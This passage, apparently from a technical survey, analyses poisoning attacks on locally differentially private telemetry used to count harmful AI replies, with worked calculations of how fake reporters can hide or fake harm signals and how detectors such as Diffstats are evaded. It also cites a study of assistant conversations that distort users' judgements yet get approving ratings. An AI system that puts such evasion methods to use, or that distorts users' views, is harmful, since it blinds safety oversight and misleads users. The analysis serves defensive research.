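Cao and colleagues prove that the maximal gain rises as ε falls for all three protocols, and they call this a fundamental trade-off between security and privacy. A smaller ε requires a larger correction for noise, and this correction magnifies the fake reports in full because they contain no noise. The table shows the gain calculated from the formulas, in percentage points, for one target with a true frequency of 1% and a fake share of 5%.

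| Attack | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer, honestly randomised | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Maximal gain, unary encoding or local hashing | 25.4 | 15.8 | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| Maximal gain, k-ary randomised response with 32 categories | 244 | 95 | 29 | 7.8 |

Relaxing privacy reduces the attackers' gain, but under unary encoding and local hashing it never falls below about twice the gain from an ordinary lie. K-ary randomised response becomes more resistant than either at ε = 4, where an honest device reports its true category 64% of the time.

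Li, Li and colleagues (2022) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*. They studied averages and variances of numerical data, such as incomes, and an attacker who wants to steer the server's estimate to a particular value. In stochastic rounding, one of the two protocols they attacked, the device scales its value to lie between −1 and 1 and then sends either −1 or 1. It chooses the probabilities so that the average is correct after the server divides by p − q. Half the users report their value and the other half report its square, so that the server can work out the variance.

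The attacker first estimates the number of genuine users and the sum of their values, either from published statistics or by compromising a few users. The attacker then calculates how many fake users should send 1 and how many should send −1. Li and colleagues measured success by how close the final estimate came to the intended value. They proved that for the mean this error shrinks as ε grows, so weaker privacy makes their attack more accurate. They called this "security-privacy consistency", as opposed to a security-privacy trade-off.

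Both findings are correct, because stronger privacy (smaller ε) lets the attacker move the estimate further but control it less precisely. The attacker's error comes from wrong guesses about the genuine data, which do not depend on ε, and from the noise in genuine users' reports, which grows as ε shrinks. The attacker cannot remove that noise, so with a small ε the estimate scatters widely around the intended value. But a small ε also makes the estimate easier to move. The condition that Li and colleagues derive for whether a target mean is reachable contains the factor p − q, which is about 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.05 at ε = 0.1, so for the same small shift, an attacker at ε = 0.1 needs roughly a ninth as many fake users.

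For most attacks on safety monitoring, how far the attacker can move a count matters more than how precisely. Someone who wants to set off a false alarm or hide a real one has to move the count past a threshold and does not mind overshooting. Precision would matter to someone who wanted a bad month to look exactly like an ordinary one.

The noise added at a small ε makes the precise attacker less accurate, but it makes the server's own estimate about as inaccurate even without an attack. Li and colleagues tested the attack on taxi mileages, US incomes and San Francisco retirement pay, with one fake user for every ten genuine ones. On the retirement data, even at ε = 0.1, the results averaged over 100 runs came within 2.2% of the target mean and 4% of the target variance. Single attacks would vary more than these averages. By their error formula, an attacker with perfect knowledge of the genuine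 data would typically miss the target mean by about 0.08 at ε = 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.009 at ε = 1. With no attack, the server's estimate at ε = 0.1 would typically be off by about 0.09.

### Changing the order of a list

A safety team may work through its categories in order of frequency, in which case an attacker needs only to change the order. Zhan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation*, studied this goal and concentrated on pushing targets down. A fake user cannot take away reports that support a target, so the attacker adds reports for its rivals. The skill lies in choosing which rivals to help, because reports beyond those needed to overtake a target are wasted. Zhan and colleagues calculate the cost of each overtaking as

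(p − q) × (users in the target category − users in the rival category),

and have the attacker repeatedly buy the cheapest one available.

When privacy is strong, the factor p − q is small, so an attacker needs very few fake reports. Under k-ary randomised response with 100 categories and ε = 1, p − q is about 0.017, so 17 fake reports are enough on average to close a gap of 1,000 users. This number is low partly because the ranking is already unreliable. With 100,000 honest users and no attack, noise would put two categories with that gap in the wrong order about 35% of the time.

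Zhan and colleagues ran the attack on a synthetic population of 100,000 users with 100 items, on the ages of 45,222 people in a census extract, and on 740,728 fire department records from 2024. They counted how many target-rival pairs changed places. Their method changed more pairs than fake users who picked rivals at random, and the number fell as ε grew, which agrees with the trade-off that Cao and colleagues describe. An attacker who knew only the previous published ranking, and assumed evenly spaced frequencies, still achieved at least 80% of the gain of an attacker who knew the true frequencies, and one who had noisy published frequencies achieved at least 90%.

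Promoting items is even easier. In the synthetic population at ε = 1, randomisation spreads the reports so evenly that each target receives about 1,000 and the leading item only about 109 more. If 5,000 fake users are split equally among ten targets, each target gains 500 reports and all ten rise to the top, so allocating the fake users more carefully brings no advantage.

Zhan and colleagues also tested a version of the heavy-hitter attack that removes items from the top 20 instead of adding them. (One passage in the paper refers to promotion, but the definition of success and the method both concern removal.) The attack removed all ten targets with about 1% fake users on the synthetic data and 5% on the two real datasets. It still succeeded completely at ε = 6 on the synthetic and census data, so a large privacy budget does not protect a short list of the most common items.

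### Shifting a numerical scale

Some safety data would be numerical, such as a severity score. *On the Robustness of LDP Protocols for Numerical Attributes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with the study of means, tests how far fake users can push a whole distribution towards the top of its range. Most of the protocols it tests divide the range into 32 bins and treat each bin as a category. The server then sets negative estimates to zero and adjusts the rest so that they add up to one.

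The simulations included two versions of local hashing and two of HST, the protocol with random lists of signs. In one version the user's device picks the hash function or list, and in the other the server assigns it. The simulations also included Square Wave, in which the device sends a number that is probably close to its true value, without first sorting that value into a bin. The server then looks for the smooth distribution that best fits all the numbers it receives.

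The table gives results for 2.2 million New York taxi pickup times with 5% fake users. Each figure is the shift in the estimated average, as a fraction of the whole range. Fake users who claimed the highest value and randomised honestly would shift it by about 0.02. The largest possible shift is about 0.39, at which the server's estimate would place everybody in the top bin.

| Protocol | Shift at ε = 0.2 | Shift at ε = 1 |
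|---|---|---|
| HST, server assigns the signs | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Local hashing, server assigns the function | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Square Wave | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Unary encoding, with extra 1s as disguise | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Local hashing, device picks the function | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| k-ary randomised response | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Unary encoding, without disguise | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| HST, device picks the signs | 0.39 | 0.39 |

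In the bottom three rows, making 5% of reporters fake at ε = 1 moves the entire estimated distribution into the top bin. Under unary encoding, the gain formula shows that fake strings whose only 1 is in the top bin lower the estimate for every other bin by about 5.9 points. Pickup times are spread fairly evenly over the day, so most bins hold about 3% of trips and their estimates fall below zero. The server sets these negative estimates to zero, which leaves everything in the top bin. With 1% fake users, the other bins stay positive and the shift is 0.03. Li and colleagues observe that at ε = 1 and above, the attacks generally have little more effect than submitting false values through the honest randomiser, but the taxi data are an exception because the distribution is so flat.

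Server-assigned functions help because the attacker can no longer choose which other bins a report supports. The device still randomises the bucket, so for any function the server assigns, no report is more than e^ε times as likely under one answer as under another, which is all that local differential privacy requires. Cao and colleagues' warning therefore seems too strong. They had warned that an untrusted server could assign a function that gives each category its own bucket, so that the bucket reveals the user's answer.

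The number of buckets also affects how far an attacker can shift the estimates. Li and colleagues prove that, before the server adjusts the estimates, fewer buckets mean a smaller expected shift, because each report then supports more categories and the attacker cannot concentrate its effect. HST is equivalent to local hashing with two buckets. At ε = 1, a fake report in HST counts for at most 2.2 users in a single category, compared with about 3.2 when the number of buckets is chosen for accuracy. However, when everyone is honest, HST's typical error is about 13% larger than with the number of buckets chosen for accuracy.

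Square Wave would have looked almost immune if the simulations had tested only the obvious attack, in which all fake users send values in the topmost bin. The server's smoothing averaged away the resulting spike, and the attack often had less effect than lying about the values but randomising them honestly. Spreading the fake values over a wider band at the top restored the effect, and at ε = 0.1 each fake user then had more effect than ten who randomised honestly.

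*Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs* extends this work to social networks that change over time. In these attacks, fake users report invented connections to distort statistics such as how well connected a chosen person is.

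## Calculations for a safety feedback counter

The simulated attacks mostly used long lists of categories and 5% fake users. A safety team might instead keep a single count, the share of users who received a harmful reply, and face a smaller share of fake users. Suppose 100,000 genuine users each send one report at ε = 1, the true answer is yes for 2% of them, and an attacker adds 1,000 fake users, about 1% of all reporters. This counter is hypothetical, and its figures come from the correction formula, not measurements of a real system.

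### Adding and removing complaints

In the earlier example with ε = ln 3, a fake yes counted as 1.5 harmed users and a fake no as −0.5. For any ε, the weights under randomised response are

fake yes: e^ε/(e^ε − 1)  
fake no: −1/(e^ε − 1)

which are 1.58 and −0.58 at ε = 1.

If the 1,000 fake users send "yes", the server counts 1,582 fake complaints on top of the 2,000 real ones. It divides the total by 101,000 reporters and gets 3.55% on average. If they send "no", they cancel 582 real complaints, and the average estimate falls to 1.40%. A counter without privacy noise would show 2.97% in the first case and 1.98% in the second.

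The extra weight of 0.58 makes a fake yes 58% stronger than in an ordinary count, but it gives a far bigger advantage to someone who wants to hide harm. In an ordinary count, fake no reports can only dilute the displayed rate, so halving it would take 100,000 fake users, as many as there are genuine ones. On the private counter, about 1,690 fake users can halve the rate, and about 3,440 can bring the expected estimate to zero, which no number of fake users could do to an ordinary count.

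After months at 2%, a reading of zero would look odd, and one well below zero even more so. A careful attacker would probably lower the reading only to something believable, such as 1%.

### Noise and bias

With no attack, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points, nearly all of it from the randomisation. The 1,000 fake yes reports move the estimate by five times that. The 1,000 fake no reports lower it by 0.60 points, slightly less than two standard deviations. Chance alone produces a drop at least that large in about one count in forty, so the team could not tell this attack from chance using a single month's figure.

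Averaging twelve monthly counts with fresh noise would cut the standard deviation to 0.09 percentage points, because the noise in honest users' reports raises the estimate in some months and lowers it in others. The fake users lower the estimate every month, so the average would stay at 1.40%. The true rate of 2% would then be almost seven standard deviations away, and the team would be more confident in a wrong estimate than it was after one month.

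A long record does help if the attack starts partway through. Six clean months followed by six attacked ones would show a drop of more than three standard deviations, but the drop would look like an improvement in the model.

Repeated collection also weakens privacy. Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that if a device using the two-coin method answers yes 75 times out of 100, the chance that its true answer is no is about 1 in 10^24. They propose that the device randomise its answer once, store the result and base all later reports on it. As long as users' true answers stay the same, the error from this first randomisation also stays the same, so averaging cannot remove it either, but it cancels out when the team compares one month with the next.

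### How the multipliers depend on ε

The table repeats the calculation for other privacy budgets, with the same 100,000 genuine users and a true rate of 2%.

| ε | A fake yes counts as | A fake no counts as | Estimate with 1,000 fake yes reports | Estimate with 1,000 fake no reports | Fake no reports needed to reach zero | Honest standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5 | −9.5 | 12.4% | −7.4% | 210 | 3.2 |
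| 0.5 | 2.54 | −1.54 | 4.50% | 0.45% | 1,300 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.58 | −0.58 | 3.55% | 1.40% | 3,440 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.16 | −0.16 | 3.13% | 1.83% | 12,800 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.02 | −0.02 | 2.99% | 1.96% | 107,000 | 0.06 |
| No noise | 1 | 0 | 2.97% | 1.98% | Impossible | 0.04 |

At ε = 4, the extra weakness almost disappears, and an attacker would need more fake users than real ones to remove the genuine complaints. This holds only for a single yes-or-no question, because a fake report still counts about double under unary encoding or local hashing.

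At ε = 0.1 the attack is powerful, but the counter is hardly worth attacking because its standard deviation is larger than the rate it is supposed to measure. Even in a month without fake users, the estimate could easily be 5% or −1%. The attack matters most at intermediate values of ε, where the estimate is good enough for a team to rely on and each fake "no" still removes a sizeable part of a complaint from it.

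### Harms too rare to count

Most serious harms are much rarer than 2%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives initial estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

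For a private counter to register a rate f, the rate has to stand out from the noise. If f must be at least three standard deviations, the number of reports needed is

N = 9 × [e^ε/(e^ε − 1)² + f(1 − f)] / f².

The first term in the brackets is the privacy noise and the second is the sampling error. At ε = 1 and f = 0.01%, the privacy noise is 0.92 and the sampling error is 0.0001, so N is about 830 million.

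| True rate | Reports needed at ε = 1 | Reports needed at ε = 4 | Reports needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 3.7 million | 82,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.07% | 17 million | 360,000 | 13,000 |
| 0.01% | 830 million | 17 million | 90,000 |

These figures apply only if every reporter is honest. Even then, they are somewhat optimistic, because an alert set at exactly three standard deviations would catch a harm of that size only half the time. At 0.01%, catching it nine times in ten would take about 1.7 billion reports.

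The number of reports needed grows with the inverse square of the rate being measured, and harmful replies are rarer than the conversations in which they might occur. If one in ten messages with signs of psychosis or mania got a bad reply, bad replies would affect 0.001% of all messages. Measuring that rate at ε = 1 would take 83 billion reports.

Google's experience was similar. Erlingsson and colleagues put the number of reports needed to detect an item with a frequency of 0.01% at 10 billion, with ε = ln 3. A single yes-or-no question would need about 675 million at that setting. Their system needs more because it searches for many items at once, which requires a noisier encoding and a stricter test for each item. In *Prochlo* (2017), Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues looked back on three years of running the system in Chrome. They warn that a signal shared by up to a million out of a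 billion reports may go unnoticed. They also say that in a substantial fraction of cases, developers could not get anything useful from the data.

Estimates of rare harms are also easier to falsify. In a count of 830 million reports with a true rate of 0.01%, about 52,000 fake yes reports (0.006% of reporters) would double the estimate, and about 142,000 fake no reports (0.017%) would reduce it to zero. With fewer reports, an estimate of zero or slightly below is normal for a harm this rare, so no one could tell from the estimate that fake reports had lowered it.

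### False alarms

Suppose the team investigates whenever the 2% counter reads above 3%. At ε = 1, chance alone would trigger an alert about once in 1,800 counts. About 640 fake yes reports would raise the expected estimate to 3%, giving an even chance of an alert. An ordinary counter would need about 1,030 fake yes reports to reach 3%.

The comparison changes if the team instead sets the alarm threshold by the noise, at three standard deviations above the usual 2% rate. An ordinary counter has little noise, so its threshold would be only 0.13 percentage points above the usual rate, and about 140 fake users could reach it. The private counter's threshold would be 0.92 points above, and reaching it would take about 590. An attacker therefore needs more fake users to cause this kind of false alarm on the private counter, but only because noise makes that counter less sensitive. It would usually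 miss a real rise of half a point too.

Some teams would prefer to track month-to-month changes. Fake users who always send the same answer have almost no effect on this comparison. But if the 1,000 fake users send "no" one month and "yes" the next, the estimate rises from 1.40% to 3.55%, about twice the increase they could cause in an ordinary count.

With ordinary feedback, a team that suspects a false alarm could read the conversations behind a sudden rise in complaints. Here the server has only noisy answers, so the team would have to look for evidence elsewhere. Bittau and colleagues complain that data collected in this way rules out "any form of manual vetting".

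Honest mistakes can also cause alarms, because the correction removes only the noise that the device added. If the true rate is 0.01% and one unharmed user in a thousand reports harm by mistake, mistaken complaints outnumber real ones ten to one. OpenAI describes the same problem in automatically detecting unsafe conversations. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

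### Hidden harms

Suppose the true rate doubles to 4%, above the 3% line. At ε = 1, about 1,630 fake "no" reports bring the expected estimate back down to the line, and about 3,320 bring it back to 2%. On an ordinary counter, the same reductions would take about 33,000 and 100,000 fake users. Privacy noise cuts the number of fake users needed to raise a false alarm at a fixed line by a factor of about 1.6, and the number needed to hide a real problem by a factor of about 20.

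At ε = 4, pulling the estimate down to the line would take about 20,600 fake users, close to the ordinary figure. This is a strong argument for a larger ε if a developer fears suppression more than false alarms, though a larger ε weakens the privacy of the people who report.

Some harms stay hidden even without an attacker, because the affected users do not complain. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Some conversations had moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", meaning that they might distort a user's view of reality, value judgements or actions. These received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general. Where a distortion seemed to have happened, ratings were still above average for distorted views of reality but well below average for distorted value judgements and actions. Each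 rating covers a whole conversation, so it is unclear which replies users liked. Still, a counter built on such ratings could miss some harms even if every reporter were genuine.

### Small subgroups

A harm may also be concentrated in one group, such as speakers of one language. If the 100,000 users are divided into 50 groups of 2,000 and the rate in one group rises from 2% to 22%, the overall rate goes up by only 0.4 points. That is little more than one standard deviation, and the team would probably miss it. A separate count for that group has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the 20-point rise is about nine standard deviations.

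Bittau and colleagues recommend splitting the data for this reason. In their example, finding out which of 1,000 applications use which of 100 system functions would require reports from a trillion users. Splitting the reports by function cuts this to 10 billion. But each report must then show the server which function it concerns, which can greatly weaken the privacy guarantee. Grouping reports by whether the conversation was about self-harm would reveal the information the noise is meant to protect, though grouping them by country would reveal little about most people.

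With 50 separate counts and each alert set at three standard deviations, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 6.5% per round. Erlingsson and colleagues handle this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Their rule would raise the threshold to only 3.1 standard deviations for 50 counts, and to about 4.4 for the 8,616 candidate homepages they checked in Chrome.

Small groups are also easy to attack if users can choose which group they report from. About 87 fake yes reports would push a group of 2,000 from 2% to its alert line but raise the overall count by less than half a standard deviation. Hiding the rise to 22% would take about 660 fake no reports, compared with 20,000 in an ordinary count of the same group. Those 660 reports would also bring the overall estimate back to 2%, so comparing the group with the total would not expose them.

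## Tests of detection and repair after the reports arrive

The attacks and calculations so far assume that the server counts every allowed report and accepts the result. Without changing users' devices, a server can also look for reports that are too similar to each other, or adjust estimates that can't be valid frequencies.

### Normalisation

Cao and colleagues tested three countermeasures. The simplest is normalisation, in which the server subtracts the lowest estimate from every category's estimate, then divides each result by the sum of the results, so that none is negative and they add up to one. The table shows the maximal gain attack's total gain for ten target cities in the census data, with 5% fake users and ε = 1.

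| Protocol | No defence | Normalisation | Removing detected fake users | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-ary randomised response | 2.72 | 0.43 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Unary encoding | 1.58 | 0.46 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Local hashing | 1.18 | 0.43 | 1.18 | 0.43 |

A gain of 1 is a total of 100 percentage points across the ten targets. Gains can exceed 1 because the correction formula does not keep estimates between 0 and 1. Under unary encoding, a fake string with all ten target bits set counts as 3.16 people in each target, or about 32 in total, so fake users who make up 5% of reporters add 1.58. The same string subtracts 1.16 people from every category where it has a 0, which pushes many of the other estimates below zero.

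Normalisation brings the total back to a possible value, but the ten cities still gain 43 to 46 points. The same fake users could add at most five points by lying and then randomising honestly. Normalisation also leaves the order of the categories unchanged, so it does not protect a list of the most common items. It would harm a yes-or-no count, because this version always sets the lowest category to zero and would erase every complaint.

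A gentler adjustment, Norm-Sub, sets negative estimates to zero and shifts the others by an equal amount so that they add up to one. It doesn't change a plausible yes-or-no estimate, but with many categories it can help the attacker. In the simulation with taxi pickup times, this kind of adjustment moved the whole distribution into the top bin. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* (Liao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in queries about the share of users whose values lie between two limits. Norm-Sub greatly amplified the paper's attacks, which gave a fake user five to ten times the influence of a normal one.

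### Searching for suspicious combinations

The second countermeasure is meant to identify the fake users. Under unary encoding, every fake string has a 1 in all the targets' places, which is rare in honest strings. The server uses frequent itemset mining to find groups of categories that often appear together as 1s. If a group's count exceeds a threshold based on what honest users could produce by chance, the server treats the group as the attacker's targets and discards every string that has a 1 for all of them. Cao and colleagues set the threshold so that chance alone would exceed it at most 1% of the time.

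Whether detection works depends on the number of targets. The census test has about 410,000 reports, of which 20,500 are fake. With ten targets, only one or two honest reports would support all of them, so the fake ones stand out. With two targets, honest reports often support both, so the rule flags an attack only when more than about 57,400 reports do. If both targets are rare, only about 48,700 reports support both, including the fake ones, and the attack goes unnoticed. With three targets, the threshold falls to about 16,000 and the count is about 28,100, so the attack is detected. These calculations agree with the experiments, where detection worked with three or more targets.

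Even then, the server discards some genuine users' reports. With three targets, it would discard about 7,600 honest strings along with the 20,500 fake ones. Users who really belong to one of the targets are almost twice as likely as others to send a string that gets discarded.

Detection also failed when fake users made up 0.1% or less of reporters, because their shared combination was too rare to appear on the list of frequent groups. Under local hashing, it failed with ten targets because different fake users supported different subsets of them, so the server found no suspicious group. Detection worked only with three to five targets.

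Cao and colleagues then deliberately applied the same idea to unary encoding by having each fake user support a random subset of the targets. If each supports five of the ten, any three targets appear together in only about 1,700 fake strings and 7,600 honest ones, well below the threshold. This reduces the attacker's gain before normalisation from 1.58 to about 0.5, which is still ten times the gain from ordinary lies.

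An attack on a single target leaves no combination of targets to detect, so the third countermeasure uses conditional probabilities. An honest string contains a little information about the user's true category, while the extra 1s in a fake string are random. Strings that support the target are therefore a little less likely to support some other common category. The server checks the N categories with the highest estimates and flags the one for which this probability is lowest. The best N varies with the share of fake users, and Cao and colleagues chose it for each share by trying every value from 1 to 20. A real server could not choose N this way, because it would have no correct answer to check against.

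This check identifies the target category but not the fake users. The server can replace that category's estimate with the share left over from the other categories. In one test with local hashing and 10% fake users, the attack still gained 9.5 points after this repair, about the same as from ordinary lies.

### Repair based on assumptions about the attack

Another approach keeps all the reports and subtracts what the fake ones probably contributed. Sun, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *LDPRecover*, treat each estimate as a weighted average of the estimates that genuine and fake users would produce separately. If there are η fake users for every genuine one, then

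genuine estimate = (1 + η) × observed estimate − η × fake estimate.

The server has no access to η or the fake estimate. By default, the method sets η to 0.2, although the true value in most tests was 0.053. It also assumes that each fake report supports exactly one category, which fixes the sum of the fake estimates at (1 − qd)/(p − q). It divides this sum equally among the categories with positive estimates and subtracts the result as in the formula. It then adjusts the estimates so that none is negative and they add up to one.

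In tests on census and fire department data with 5% fake users, LDPRecover removed almost all of the gain in the targeted items' estimated frequencies in most cases. It also tolerated bad guesses of η, the proportion of fake users. In one test with η set to 0.4, the mean squared error still fell from 0.088 to 0.00014.

However, the assumption of one category per report does not fit the strongest attack on unary encoding, which adds extra 1s to disguise fake reports. With 102 categories and ε = 0.5, as in the census tests, a fake string with a single 1 lowers the sum of the estimates by 306, while a disguised one lowers it by about 4. According to Sun and colleagues, each fake user in the tests promoted only one target.

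The mistake may matter less than it seems, because LDPRecover subtracts the same amount from every positive estimate and its last step then shifts them all equally, so the two shifts largely cancel. The result is close to applying Norm-Sub to estimates multiplied by 1 + η.

Repair can also add error when there is no attack. On clean data with unary encoding, LDPRecover raised the mean squared error about fourteenfold for the census data and by a quarter for the fire department data. It reduced the error under k-ary randomised response, which is noisier to begin with. After repair, the error was nearly the same for all three protocols, which suggests that most of it came from the repair. A server that uses this method therefore needs a way to detect attacks.

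*LDPGuard* (Huang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the percentage of fake users instead of assuming it, then applies a defence designed for the particular attack, so its designers must have anticipated that attack. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the method needs two rounds of reports, which may not be practical. An attacker who knew about the second round could behave differently in it.

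### Detecting the attack without knowing its targets

Li and colleagues assume that the server knows only the protocol's settings and the reports. Diffstats, their detector of fake users, exploits a flaw in how the maximal gain attack disguises fake strings. The fake strings all have the same number of 1s, while the number in honest users' strings varies. With 1,024 categories and ε = 1, honest users' strings contain about 276 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 14. If a million reports all come from honest users, about 28,000 should contain exactly 275 ones. If 50,000 of the million are fake and each contains 275 ones, the server finds about 77,000 reports with that count.

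Diffstats looks for string lengths, in this sense, whose counts differ from what the protocol predicts. Among strings of those lengths, it finds the categories supported most often and groups strings that support the same combination of them. It removes each group in turn and measures how well the remaining strings fit the predicted distribution. It then labels the group whose removal gives the best fit as fake.

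The tests used a synthetic population of a million users, emoji statistics with 1,496 emojis, and fire department calls with 296 units. They measured F1 score, which approaches 1 only if a detector finds most fake users and wrongly flags few genuine ones. Against the maximal gain attack, Diffstats scored about 0.8 in most cases, versus 0.3 for frequent itemset mining, and was up to 120 times faster. It also detected attackers who supported varying subsets of the targets.

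Li and colleagues then designed an attack that defeats their detector, Diffstats. In this adaptive pattern attack, the fake strings vary in their number of 1s as honest strings do, and each supports only some of the targets. Diffstats scored 0 against it on all three datasets, with 1% to 10% of users fake and ε from 0.1 to 1. If each fake string supports four of ten targets, ε is 1 and 5% of users are fake, the attacker's gain under unary encoding, calculated from the gain formula, is about 28 points. This is still more than five times the gain from ordinary lies.

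Diffstats also needs a long list of categories. With ten categories at ε = 1, about a quarter of honest strings have the average number of 1s, so a group of fake strings with that number stands out much less. It cannot check k-ary randomised response, the protocol usually recommended for short lists, in which each report names one category. A developer with ten categories of harm might therefore have no way of picking out the fake users.

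For such cases, Li and colleagues offer a second detector, which can show only that an attack is taking place. It discards estimates so low that they could be noise around a true frequency of zero, then adds up the remaining estimated counts. Without an attack, the total should exceed the number of users by no more than a small margin. An attack that raises the estimates for its target categories also lowers the estimates for others, so a sum of all the estimates would hide the increase. Under k-ary randomised response, that sum always equals the number of users, whatever the fake users send. Discarding the low estimates first makes the excess visible.

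Each accuracy figure comes from 40 trials, half of them with an attack, so guessing would score 50%. Against the adaptive pattern attack, accuracy was 98% to 100% in every test with at least 5% fake users. The table shows the results for 1% fake users at ε = 0.5.

| Data | Unary encoding | Local hashing | HST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 1,000,000 users | 98% | 88% | 53% |
| Fire department, 723,090 users | 50% | 65% | 53% |
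| Emoji, 218,477 users | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In most of these cases the detector did no better than a coin toss. It did better on k-ary randomised response, where it was right in all 40 trials at 1% and its accuracy never fell below 88%. The trials are too few to show how often it would raise a false alarm in regular use. Even if it raised none in 20 clean trials, that would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of one in seven.

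None of these detectors would protect the yes-or-no counter in the earlier calculations. The counter has only two answers, so there are no combinations to search for. The estimated shares of yes and no always add up to one, and 1,000 fake users change the result from 2% to either 3.55% or 1.40%, both of which are possible rates.

### Comparing the repairs

When a detector signals an attack but cannot identify the fake reports, the server can collect the data again or try to repair the estimates. Li and colleagues compared five repair methods, including a new one called robust segment normalisation. They measured the mean squared error and the attacker's remaining gain per target, relative to the gain from ordinary lies.

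| Method | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Subtracts the lowest estimate and rescales the rest | Reduced the attacker's gain most, but its error stayed about the same whatever the data or settings |
| Norm-Sub | Sets negative estimates to zero and shifts the rest | Performed about as well as LDPRecover under attack |
| LDPRecover | Subtracts an assumed fake contribution first | Did worse than the ordinary methods in most clean tests |
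| Base-Cut | Keeps only estimates above a noise threshold | Did worst under attack with k-ary randomised response |
| Robust segment normalisation | Adjusts only estimates that noise could have made negative, then rescales them all | Had the lowest error in most clean tests and kept more of the genuinely common items under attack |

They recommend the last method in general, and normalisation only where the noise is very large, as with k-ary randomised response on a long list at a small ε. Most surprisingly, Norm-Sub, which was designed only to reduce noise, did about as well as a method built to undo attacks. Li and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit comes from requiring estimates to be non-negative and add up to one. LDPRecover's formula supports this, since it does little more than enforce those two constraints when the targets are unknown.

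A newer detector, *PEEL*, compresses each randomised report into a code from which the server can exactly reconstruct the report if it was encoded correctly, while tampering leaves a mismatch. But under k-ary randomised response every category is an allowed report, so a fake user who picks one and encodes it correctly should leave no mismatch.

### Lies that follow the protocol

All these detectors flag reports that honest randomisation would be unlikely to produce, so they cannot find a fake user who chooses a false answer and then randomises it properly. If the fake user claims answer v, the report has the same distribution as that of a genuine user whose answer is v. No analysis of the reports can therefore distinguish a thousand such fake users from a thousand more genuine users with that answer. Removing the privacy noise would not help, because this attack works on any protocol, as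 *Robustness of Locally Differentially Private Graph Analysis Against Poisoning* (2022) notes.

Sun and colleagues tried to extend LDPRecover to such lies. Their version draws many random subsets of users, sorts the subsets into two clusters and treats the larger cluster as genuine. In one test on k-ary randomised response, recovery was 48.9% more accurate than with clustering alone. But the subsets would look the same if people really held those answers, so the improvement probably comes from the adjustments that reduce noise. The mean squared error under this attack was between 0.00052 and 0.00062, compared with 0.00059 on clean data. The lies had too small an effect to show up in an average over 102 categories, though they could still matter in a single category.

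A server needs information from outside the reports to find such users. Cao and colleagues mention that social networks use content, behaviour and links between users to find fake accounts. Telemetry often has no such links, and systems like Apple's deliberately discard identifiers that could help.

Another option is proof of work, in which each device must solve a computational puzzle before it can report. In Cao and colleagues' example, the device searches for a string whose hash begins with 32 zeros, which takes about four billion attempts on average. A phone that makes a million attempts per second would need over an hour, while an attacker's machine that makes a billion per second would need about four seconds. The puzzle would therefore burden genuine users far more than the attacker.

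Account age might be more useful, because it reveals little about a user's answer. Suppose the yes-or-no counter has 100,000 genuine users and 1,000 fake ones who claim harm and randomise honestly at ε = 1. The fake users raise the overall rate from 2% to about 3%, a rise of roughly three standard deviations. If 10,000 of the reporters have new accounts, including all the fakes, the rate among new accounts is 11.8%, about ten standard deviations above 2%. An attacker could avoid standing out this way by buying old accounts, which would probably cost more. But a high rate among new users could be genuine, for example if the product had just launched in a language that the model handles badly.

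### When a real surge looks like an attack

Detectors that look for badly randomised reports should raise no more false alarms than usual during a genuine surge in complaints, because devices still randomise correctly however many people have been harmed. But defences that compare the estimates with past ones could mistake the surge for an attack.

LDPRecover has a version for servers that know which categories the attacker is promoting. Sun and colleagues suggest identifying these categories by predicting each category's frequency from its history and flagging large departures. In their tests, this version pushed estimates for the targeted categories below their true frequencies. Suppose a real problem raises one of 32 categories of harm from 1% to 5%, and the server flags it as a target. With unary encoding, ε = 1 and an assumed one fake user for every five genuine ones (η = 0.2), the method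 subtracts 87 percentage points from that category's estimate and then replaces the negative result with zero. The estimate would still be zero if the server assumed only one fake user per hundred genuine ones.

Someone who wanted to hide a real problem could exploit this by forging complaints about it that the server would detect. The repair would then remove the genuine complaints along with the forged ones. A safety team using such a method should therefore keep the unrepaired estimate and test the model for the flagged harm before accepting the correction.

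## Protocols that stop malformed reports

A zero-knowledge proof lets a device prove that it produced its report by running the agreed randomiser on an allowed answer, without revealing anything else. If every device supplies such a proof, the server can check that each report was properly randomised instead of relying on guesswork.

Along with the proof, the protocol needs randomness from both the device and the server. A fake user who chose all the random numbers could pick ones that produce the desired report, while a server that chose them all would know the noise and could remove it.

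### Letting the server draw the report

In Kato and colleagues' protocol, the server draws each report from a list that the device prepares. For the yes-or-no question at ε = ln 3, an honest device sends its true answer three times in four. The device therefore writes a list of four entries, three with the true answer and one with the opposite, and encrypts them all. The server picks a position, and a technique called oblivious transfer lets it decrypt only the entry there, without the device learning which position the server picked. The server receives the true answer with probability three quarters, as in ordinary randomised response.

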